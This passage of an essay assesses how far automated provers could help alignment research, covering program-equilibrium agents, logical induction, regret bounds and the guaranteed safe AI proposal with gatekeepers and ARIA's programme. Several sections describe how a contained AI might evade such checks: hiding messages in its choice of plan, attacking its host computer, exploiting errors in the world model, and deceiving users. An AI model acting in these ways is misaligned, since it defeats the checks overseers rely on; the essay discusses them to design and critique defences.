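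A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement made the more general objection that work on any one model of a self-improving AI is very unlikely to matter, because so many models are possible. Yudkowsky replied that the work has to start somewhere. He argued by analogy that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of writing a practical chess program. A prover can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every theorem in the paper.

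### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, so the usual analysis predicts that both will defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code.

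Earlier researchers had already found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a copy with a renamed variable. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a more flexible program, now called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable for two FairBots, but they cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops a parent agent from trusting its child. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's rule, if φ is provable then φ is true. That is the premise of Löb's theorem, so φ is provable and the two FairBots cooperate.

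FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and score more. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if two things hold:

- Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

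The second condition needs the extra assumption because PA can't prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out such matches without searching for proofs. It calculates the answer level by level, counting a statement as provable on one level if it holds on every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so everything counts as provable there. After a few levels the answer stops changing, and that final answer is the agent's actual move. The table gives the first agent's move in four matches.

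| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

For this small class of agents, MIRI's researchers had something close to Alice's magic box in 2013, and it helped them find a definition. Before they had it, their best candidate was an agent called Masquerade, which met almost all their requirements but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. They found a better one, PrudentBot, only after they could use the program. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence against Bob, because a tool that only answered precise questions helped people decide what to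 build.

The same work also supports him, because the first open problem that Barasz and colleagues list is to find a natural and non-trivial definition of optimality for these agents. No agent can do best against every opponent, since for any two agents that behave differently, some third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which rewards opponents for cooperating with DefectBot. One would like to ignore opponents as perverse as TrollBot, but that requires a definition of "perverse", which being able to calculate every match didn't supply.

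Later progress also came partly from a new design. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, covers two papers on the subject, including one on programs that simulate each other. Simple simulation never ends, because each program has to simulate the other simulating it. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. Two such programs always cooperate, and if the probability is 10%, the chain of simulations stops after ten programs on average. Checking that the chain stops is easy, so a prover would have added little without the idea for this design.

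### Logical induction

Nobody knows the 10⁵⁰th decimal digit of π, but 10% seems a sensible probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assigns 100% to anything the axioms imply and 0% to anything they contradict, however long that would take to work out. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a criterion for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

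It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Every day the market sets prices, and a separate process proves a few more statements. A trader is any trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. The prices satisfy the criterion if no trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for many distant digits. A trader who sold one share for each digit would collect 30 cents and pay out 10 cents on average, for a profit of about $200 per thousand digits. So prices that satisfy the criterion can't stay at 30 cents. Many other desirable properties, such as good calibration, follow from the same definition.

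Garrabrant's later history of the discovery says that he told Demski about a proposal of his in December 2013, and they spent some months trying to prove a conjecture about it. They dropped it because learning that A implies B could make B seem much less likely. In 2014 he proposed a test using statements that look random to any fast program. To pass, an algorithm's probabilities for these statements should settle at the right frequency. His group searched for such an algorithm for about six months without success, and he found an ugly one in March 2015. That July he defined a second goal without knowing how to reach it, and a colleague reached it a couple of months later.

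In February 2016, he noticed that two of his requirements were special cases of a single one, that no gambler could beat the market. He and Jessica Taylor showed the same day that such a market exists, at least when the gamblers' bets change smoothly with the prices, and that such a market meets both requirements. They then spent six months cleaning up the theory, but the first algorithm they found already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

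Bob is right about the final step, since the definition took more than two years and the central proof took a day. But the earlier steps included at least two precisely stated problems, which delayed the group by about eight months in total. A prover that could produce an algorithm, and not just Alice's single bit, might have removed most of that delay.

It's less clear that this would have brought the discovery forward by eight months. In late 2015, Garrabrant found a cleaner algorithm for his test. It combined many hypotheses, each of which could decline to predict on a given day, like a gambler who chooses when to bet. He might not have thought of the market if a machine had given him a working algorithm a year earlier.

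### Whether "a week or a month" is right

The estimate fits the Löbian obstacle well but seems too low for logical induction. Across all three cases, several months saved seems easier to defend. That is still far less than the decades by which Bob thinks a prover would have advanced some other fields, so his broader point still holds.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gives another example that favours Bob in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013). MIRI's researchers had just found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Muehlhauser asks why nobody had done this before 2013, even though the ideas it builds on go back at least to the 1940s. He thinks theoretical discovery is often needlessly slow, partly because it may bring little personal reward, which would mean that this result was delayed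 by a lack of people who wanted it.

Several commenters disagreed with him. One said that the path from old ideas to a new one looks short only after somebody has found it. Another, who worked on verification for robotics, had usually made progress by combining tools that were each fairly rare in the field. General AI models may be able to help with that, since they know something about almost every field, and Xie most often found an established method in a new setting when reading OpenAI's results. But Alice's box offers less help than a well-read collaborator would.

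Any estimate based on finished work is also suspect, because when proofs take a lot of work, researchers avoid questions that would need hundreds of them. With a fast prover, a group could have tried a hundred definitions of optimality for Barasz's agents and discarded those that no agent or every agent satisfied. Yudkowsky says in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that work is more valuable when people can find out whether a proof goes through than when it relies on verbal argument and intuition. A prover would let them find out sooner. This would speed up finding definitions as well as proving theorems, although people would still have to think of the candidate definitions and decide whether the remaining ones meant anything.

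### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Bob's estimate is about MIRI's work, and some other alignment theory involves a lot more proof. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to build a mathematical theory of agents from the theory of machine learning. Many of the theorems it aims for are regret bounds. Over *n* steps, an agent's regret is

regret(*n*) = best expected reward for someone who knows the environment − the agent's expected reward.

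Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another on 40%. Over 1,000 plays, someone who knows this and always plays the better machine expects $600. An agent that alternates between them expects $500, so its regret is $100 and keeps growing at the same rate. If an agent learns which machine is better, its regret per play falls towards zero. A useful theorem would guarantee this for every environment in some large class.

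No such guarantee is possible if the environment contains traps. If one of two identical buttons destroys the agent, it can't learn which one by trying them. In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that can sometimes hand a decision to an adviser, assuming the adviser avoids traps and has some chance of choosing the best action. The result covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent that starts with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment.

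A prover could try to extend this theorem's bound to infinite lists of hypotheses, or look for a counterexample in the case where the adviser makes rare mistakes. People can already state both questions precisely. Kosoy and Alex Appel have also developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the real world, and the proofs alone took several separate posts. For this kind of research, an estimate that a prover would have saved only a month in a decade seems too low.

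Bob's objection still partly applies to the agenda. Somebody has to choose a class of environments that includes something like the real world, and low regret is only good for people if the reward measures what they want. But Kosoy's work shows that alignment theorists can have many well-posed problems to work on before they have a definition of alignment.

Real AI provers have provided little evidence so far. The proofs that attracted attention in 2025 and 2026 were for problems in established areas of mathematics and computer science, and no comparable result in agent foundations has become widely known. This is only weak evidence for Bob, because OpenAI's staff chose the problems for its largest release and agent foundations is a very small field.

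### Proofs that nobody understands

Some people who like formal methods doubt that these methods would give alignment theorists what they need. One of them imagines an alien sending a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Coq, another proof assistant. Running the file would give some evidence that the hypothesis is true, but nobody would learn why by reading a gigabyte of proof. This sceptic thinks agent-foundations researchers care mostly about understanding why results are true, and so expects proof assistants to help them less than one might hope.

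A friend of the sceptic suggested cutting a million-line proof into 1,000-line pieces and giving each piece to a different expert. The sceptic guessed that this would make people two or three times as sure of the result as just running the file would. Each of the thousand experts would still understand only a thousandth of the proof.

The worry is most serious for research whose main product is a better concept. If the logical induction criterion had arrived in a huge file with a proof that some algorithm satisfied it, the useful part would have been the paragraph explaining the criterion in terms of gamblers. There is no particular reason to expect a prover to write that paragraph, and Aryal's finding that OpenAI's proofs rarely reuse their own intermediate results isn't encouraging.

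But answers from a machine can also lead people to an explanation. Barasz and Herreshoff's program only reported who cooperated with whom, yet having it made general theorems about the agents much easier to prove. One of these theorems explains why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. Suppose an agent bases its choice only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, as CooperateBot does. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This argument takes only a few lines and explains why every simpler design failed.

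## The guaranteed safe AI proposal to prove narrower claims about a modelled world

The pessimists' objection still allows theorems that don't mention alignment. Suppose an AI plans when to open the gates of a dam. Without defining human values, engineers can describe the reservoir, the gates and the rain mathematically, set limits on the water level and on the flow into the river below, and ask for a proof that a particular plan keeps within both limits. Stating this theorem doesn't require the description of the whole world or the way to score every outcome that Soares's list called for.

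Guaranteed safe AI extends this idea to many other systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general proposal. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann. David Dalrymple, who usually goes by "davidad", also designed a British research programme around the idea.

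### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI or its output meets the specification relative to the world model.

A claim that a dam's gate schedule won't flood a town, unlike a claim about a sorting program, is about what happens after the output leaves the computer, so proving it requires a model of the water. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model must cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to be a complete model of the world. A model of the dam can leave out fish, for example, unless the specification includes a limit to protect them.

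A specification also differs from the open-ended goals that worry pessimists. An AI that tries to produce as much electricity as possible can always gain by producing more. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a specification to be one that an AI could, at least in theory, satisfy completely. Once the water stays below the limit, the AI gains nothing by lowering it further. People can set a separate target for electricity, which the AI then has to reach while avoiding the forbidden states.

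One strong form of the guarantee is:

for every model *M* in a set of models, *P*(*π* breaks *φ* within time *T*, if *M* is correct) ≤ *ε*.

The policy *π* is the AI's plan or control program, *φ* is the specification, and *ε* is the highest risk that people will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like society to choose *ε* by collective deliberation. The guarantee covers a set of models because nobody knows exactly how the world works, and it must hold even for the least favourable model in the set.

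Suppose the water stands at 46 metres and must stay below 50 for a week. The plan releases enough water to lower the level by half a metre a day. Rain adds up to half a metre on an ordinary day and up to two metres on a stormy one, so the level can rise only on stormy days, by at most 1.5 metres each. Two stormy days could raise it to 49 metres and three to 50.5, so the plan can fail only if the week has at least three stormy days.

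The engineers know only that the chance of a storm on any given day is at most 1%, so their set contains a model for every probability from 0 to 1%. In the worst case, 1%, the chance of three or more storms in seven days is about 0.0034%, or 1 in 29,000, if storms are independent. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the plan passes. But real storms tend to cluster, so the true risk could be much higher than the proved one.

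These models allow any amount of rain up to half a metre on an ordinary day, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be very complicated and perhaps impossible to interpret. The model would instead list a range of things people might do, and the verifier would check them all.

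### Levels of strictness

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table condenses their three scales. The numbers are not comparable across columns, and a dash means that column's scale has ended.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
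| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The opinions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates with randomly varied details |
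| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
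| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Such sampling, combined with a guided search for failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The specification that pessimists say nobody can write is at Level 7 in the middle column. The dam needs only a Level 3 specification, along with a Level 3 world model that experts have audited and a Level 9 verifier. Much of the difficulty pessimists describe returns as the specification becomes more comprehensive. For example, a rule that an AI must never harm anyone needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but say that neither is easy to formalise in general.

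"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. Level 10 is desirable but not essential, because people can rely on the proof checker. The paper's main objection to ordinary testing is that it can find failures but can't show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its safety precautions within a day.

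Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest mixing levels within one system, with very strict models for its own sensors and weaker ones for its dealings with society. This is sensible, but a proof that depends on both kinds of model is only as trustworthy as the weaker one.

### One plan on its way through a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a checking component between the AI and the world. In the dam example, it works like this:

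1. The engineers give the AI the world model, the specification and the current water level.
2. The AI searches for a plan in any way it likes, then submits a gate schedule together with a proof.
3. The gatekeeper checks that the proof is valid and that it concerns this exact schedule, this model and this specification.
4. If the check succeeds, the schedule goes to the gates. If it fails, the gates keep following a standard schedule that the engineers already trust.

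The proof here could be the argument about three storms, written in formal logic. If the AI had proposed releasing less water, two storms might have been enough to break the limit, and the argument would then fail. The gatekeeper would also reject a safe schedule if the AI couldn't prove its safety. Using the standard schedule instead would generate less electricity but endanger nobody, provided that the standard schedule is safe.

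Omohundro gave another example in 2025 when he replied to critics. A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. He said that today's machines let anybody make any sequence, which would be dangerous if an AI could design a pathogen. He proposed that a biosafety board draw up a list *L* of permitted sequences and that a gatekeeper stand between the AI and the machine. The specification is then:

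for every sequence *s*, if the machine makes *s*, then *s* is in *L*.

This requires no theory of disease, because people decide in advance which sequences are safe, and checking a request only means looking it up in their list. The hard part is proving that no request can bypass the gatekeeper, even if an attacker opens the machine's case and rewires it. Omohundro says that physical attacks call for a model of the device and for proofs against a wider class of attackers than engineers consider today.

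A broken synthesiser that never makes anything also satisfies the specification, like the program that always returned an empty list. Buyers would want a second requirement, that the machine make any permitted sequence on request. Without it, the machine may be useless, but it still can't make a pathogen that isn't on the permitted list.

The list is also the scheme's main weakness. Biologists constantly want new sequences, and each one would have to wait for the board's approval. The board could also approve two harmless fragments that someone later joins into a harmful sequence, and the machine would still have met its specification.

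Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more flexible system, in which an AI has to show that the risk from a requested sequence is below a conservative limit. This would let scientists order new sequences, but it needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. A critic of such plans argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replied that a cruder test would be enough. It would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current technology. It would also miss pathogens that make people ill without invading their cells, such as the bacteria that cause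 cholera.

### Why the AI's weights don't matter to the proof

A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody knows how to prove much about what such a model will do. One critic of guaranteed safe AI called the weights completely intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees and says the proposal doesn't depend on such proofs. Researchers can prove limits on the behaviour of small neural networks, but Omohundro doesn't expect those methods to be practical for the models behind today's chatbots.

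The gatekeeper avoids the problem by checking what the AI submits. The argument about three storms holds for that gate schedule whether a friendly or hostile AI submitted it.

This is easiest when the AI submits a finished plan. An AI that adjusts the gates every few minutes may not have time to prove each decision, and a proof about all its future behaviour would have to cover the AI's weights after all. Ammann suggests the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs the AI with a simpler backup controller. The gatekeeper then only has to check that the backup can still take over safely.

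Suppose engineers have proved that the backup can keep the water below 50 metres whenever it takes over at 48 metres or less. Suppose also that the level can't rise by more than 0.2 metres an hour while the AI is in charge. At 47.5 metres, the water could reach 47.9 in two more hours, so the AI may continue. At 47.7, it could reach 48.1, so the backup takes over. This design doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI will do, but it works only if a safe backup exists, and it's hard to say what that would be for an AI that gives political advice or runs a company.

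The AI can still do harm in ways that the specification doesn't cover. If many plans are acceptable, it may hide a message in which one it chooses, which is why Ammann wants proofs of uniqueness where possible. It could also attack the computer it runs on while it is supposed to be looking for a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how to contain it, so the gatekeeper alone should not reassure a pessimist who thinks the danger lies in running the AI.

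### What its defenders claim for it

In her 2025 defence of guaranteed safe AI, Ammann describes it as safety engineering, a way to contain a powerful AI and still get useful work from it. She says it is no cure-all for AI risk and doesn't attempt ambitious alignment, which would mean shaping the goals or thoughts of a highly advanced AI.

She has in mind AIs more capable than those that can greatly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics just by computing. Such an AI might be able to manipulate anyone who talks to it or copy itself to other computers. She doesn't claim that the method would work against a still more capable AI, which might find a physical effect missing from every world model.

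The method suits domains that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. Ammann's examples include electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety formally seems intractable. It is also a poor fit for problems that depend on particular individuals' behaviour, though the average behaviour of a large group may be predictable enough.

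The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* range much more widely. The easiest is translating a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires both programs to do the same thing and the new one to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model covers the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Other examples include household robots that must ensure no harm comes to people, a medical AI that needs a model of the human body, and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues give no formal specification for any of these three, and Ammann's criteria would seem to exclude at least the robots, which share a home with particular people.

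A critic who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted complained about this kind of shift. He said that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI when they argue for the proposal's importance. He granted that the two arguments often come from different advocates. Ammann's narrower claims address his concern about feasibility, but they make the proposal's importance depend on how much the narrow guarantees can achieve together.

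### Do narrow guarantees add up?

A pessimist can accept proofs that the dam won't overflow and the synthesiser won't make smallpox, but still ask whether any number of such proofs would prevent an AI catastrophe. Ammann doesn't claim any one of them would. She says each application may be narrow, but people could use the same process to produce a great many applications, and that two kinds would matter most.

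She would start by securing software and critical infrastructure. A proof that a program has no exploitable bugs of a certain kind helps only defenders, whereas a program that finds bugs is equally useful to attackers. There is some evidence that this works from a project of DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few people attempted them. If AI greatly reduces that labour, rogue humans and AIs would have fewer ways to cause havoc, and companies could better protect their most capable models from theft.

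Her other application is verifying agreements between rivals. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computation used to train any AI. Each wants to know the other is complying, but neither wants to reveal its models or data. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One country could use such a proof to show that its recorded computation was below the limit. Evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give much weaker assurance unless the rivals share secrets.

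This is the better reply to a pessimist, because an enforceable limit could stop people from building the dangerous AI. Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act for the same purpose. But the proof covers only the computation on record. Ammann acknowledges that the parties also need to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. No proof about a known data centre can rule out a secret one. The countries must also want an agreement, which a proof can't bring about.

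Securing infrastructure has a different weakness, which is that defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one sufficient chain of exploits. ARIA, the British agency that funds davidad's programme, uses this to argue for verified software, since testing can miss vulnerabilities. The same problem applies to the world as a whole, because if 99 out of 100 synthesisers have gatekeepers, an AI trying to make a pathogen can use the one without.

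Even perfect coverage leaves some risk. If 1,000 systems each have a proved failure risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, the proofs alone allow up to a 10% chance that at least one fails in a given year. To bring the total down to 1 in 10,000, each system's limit would have to be 1 in 10 million. Most single failures wouldn't be catastrophes, but an intelligent opponent would look for failures that would be. Systems can also fail together. For example, a dam's controller may rely on a power grid whose proof assumes that the dam keeps supplying electricity.

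The guarantees are weakest against an AI that works by persuading people. Ammann includes such AIs in the range she wants to make safe, and a critic asked her how anyone would write a specification against exploiting human psychology. He also asked what fraction of economically valuable work the AIs would cover if the answer is to use them only for tasks with formal solutions, and nobody has given him a figure. A gatekeeper can keep an AI from talking to the public, but companies that relied on this would give up a lot of revenue, because they earn much of their money from AIs that talk to people.

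The narrow guarantees could well reduce some serious risks, and verified software seems worth having whatever one thinks of AI. The guarantees would prevent a catastrophe only if almost everyone with a dangerous AI used them or rivals used them to enforce a limit, and both conditions depend largely on politics.

### What ARIA changed and dropped

The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the largest practical trial of guaranteed safe AI. It has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Under the original plan, some teams would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A non-profit would get £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would try the result on real problems, such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people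 to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including one led by Kosoy, to define formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Together, the projects were meant to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Nine teams began work on early applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

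Later that year, ARIA cancelled the AI development part just before applications for the £18 million closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills without a special project. Results in automated proof since then suggest that he was right, at least about the skills needed for proofs.

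ARIA moved the money to the tools and later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat service. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Demonstrating a safer way to deploy AI presumably has less influence once people already have access to riskier deployments.

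Ammann succeeded davidad as programme director, and she writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The plan also lists as an open question whether to assume that leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Ammann says people don't need to trust the AIs blindly, but how much the AIs can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, which a pessimist would say is the problem the proofs were supposed to avoid.

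By late 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also invited more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. It will have a separate team attack each finished system, which is a good test because a successful attack would reveal something important that the proof had left out.

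ARIA says it is still building and testing its toolkit. The most concrete product in its public account comes from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and is still working with companies to build and test AI systems based on this work. ARIA reports no gatekeeper in charge of a real grid, supply chain or clinical trial.

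ARIA changed direction before the main demonstrations, so none of this shows that gatekeepers don't work. It is better evidence about whether people will adopt them. The programme's designers believed in the idea, but within two years they no longer expected the world to agree on it in time.

### davidad's change of mind

The programme's founder, davidad, has also become much more optimistic about alignment itself. He moved to an advisory role at ARIA and has described his view in two online dialogues. In one of them, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he tells Vals that he wasn't worried about AI risk in 2012, because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. Then the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, which persuaded him that an AI could be brilliant at strategy without any wisdom.

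Davidad now thinks that AIs which learn from all of human literature before they learn to pursue goals end up with a good understanding of what it means to be good. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good* (Alfour and davidad), he dates the change to somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and calls alignment "much much easier than I had thought". He expects AI development to lead to an acceptable outcome by default, even if AIs improve themselves. But he puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable.

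Gabriel Alfour, his partner in that dialogue, doesn't think humans or AIs have discovered any such general concept of goodness. He finds that language models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and regularly try to deceive him. Davidad concedes that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users and don't reliably embody goodness. He compares them to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam.

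ARIA says it changed the programme because of the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, not because of davidad's new optimism. He says that talking to language models about goodness restored his confidence over the past year, and he admits that his 2024 self would have found this very suspicious. His account would do little to persuade a pessimist, because a misaligned AI that was good at persuasion could have had the same effect on him.

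## The gap between the modelled world and the real one

The proof about the dam covers every model the engineers considered, but the real reservoir may not behave like any of them. A gate could jam, or a landslide could raise the water faster than any storm. Critics of guaranteed safe AI think most of the danger comes from this gap between the models and the real world, and defenders have proposed several ways to narrow it.

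### How much a wrong model costs

Let *δ* be the probability that reality lies outside the set of models. As before, *ε* is the highest risk that the proof allows if one of the models is correct. A failure can happen when all the models are wrong or when one of them is right, so

*P*(failure) ≤ *δ* × 1 + (1 − *δ*) × *ε* ≤ *δ* + *ε*.

The formula multiplies *δ* by 1 because the proof gives no protection if the models are wrong. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the bound is 1.0001%, and nearly all of it comes from *δ*, which is not proved.

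The proof can still be useful. If the risk within the models was 5% before the proof, the proof reduced the bound from about 6% to about 1%. A better proof would now barely lower the bound, which would stay at about 1% even if *ε* fell to one in a billion. Halving *δ* would lower it to about 0.5%.

Engineers could try to estimate *δ* from experience. If the models have matched reality for *n* independent weeks in a row, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a mismatch in any one week is below about 3/*n*. Getting this bound down to 1% takes 300 weeks, or almost six years, and getting it down to one in a million takes three million weeks, or more than 57,000 years. The estimate also assumes that future weeks will be like past ones, which is doubtful if an AI starts proposing plans that nobody has tried.

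The bound is a worst case, since a gate that jams in a dry week may do no harm. But an AI that searches hard for good plans can make the worst case more likely. Suppose the models overstate how fast one gate can open. Plans that rely on this gate can keep the water higher and generate more electricity, so the AI will tend to choose them, even without a bad motive. A hostile AI that noticed the mistake could choose whichever provably safe plan would do the most damage in reality.

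### A world that nobody can fully describe

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are not coming soon. His examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's onboard computing was free of certain design errors. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even what would happen if a transistor failed. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

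Dickson also points out that no drone or self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so its absence suggests it is very hard to produce. Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points, but he thinks that AI's growing mathematical ability will make formal methods much more practical and that stronger attackers will make them more necessary. The proofs of 2026 support Omohundro on mathematical ability, but Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving, and doubted that it would soon help enough with modelling.

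Biology shows how much modelling there is to do. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

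Even a perfect model of a machine helps only if it describes the machine people are using. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because its users can't inspect the computer it runs on. Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, although people would still have to trust the hardware.

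Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, likes formal verification but turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that adding a world model to a proof hasn't solved the problem, "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model is close enough to reality. He would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

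Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so other people can examine them. This is a good reply when the assumptions are few and testable, as with the maximum flow through a gate. It is much weaker when nobody knows which assumptions to include. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that scientists recently discovered RNA structures in the human gut and don't know their purpose.

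Some of the disagreement is about what the proponents promised. One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because checking that a synthesiser can't make certain pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body. That objection is right about Omohundro's list of permitted sequences. But Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that AI would not produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Proving that is a much larger task, and it is the one Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticise.

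### Models that are wrong in the safe direction

Ammann's main answer is that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour that can really occur but may also include some that can't. This also reduces the need for data about starting conditions, because a model can give an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting its exact value.

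Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at least *a* metres per second every second. Once it starts braking, it stops within

20² / (2*a*) metres.

If *a* is at least 5, as on a dry road, the car stops within 40 metres. The proof needs only this lower limit on *a*, not the exact grip of each tyre, so the result still holds if the brakes work better.

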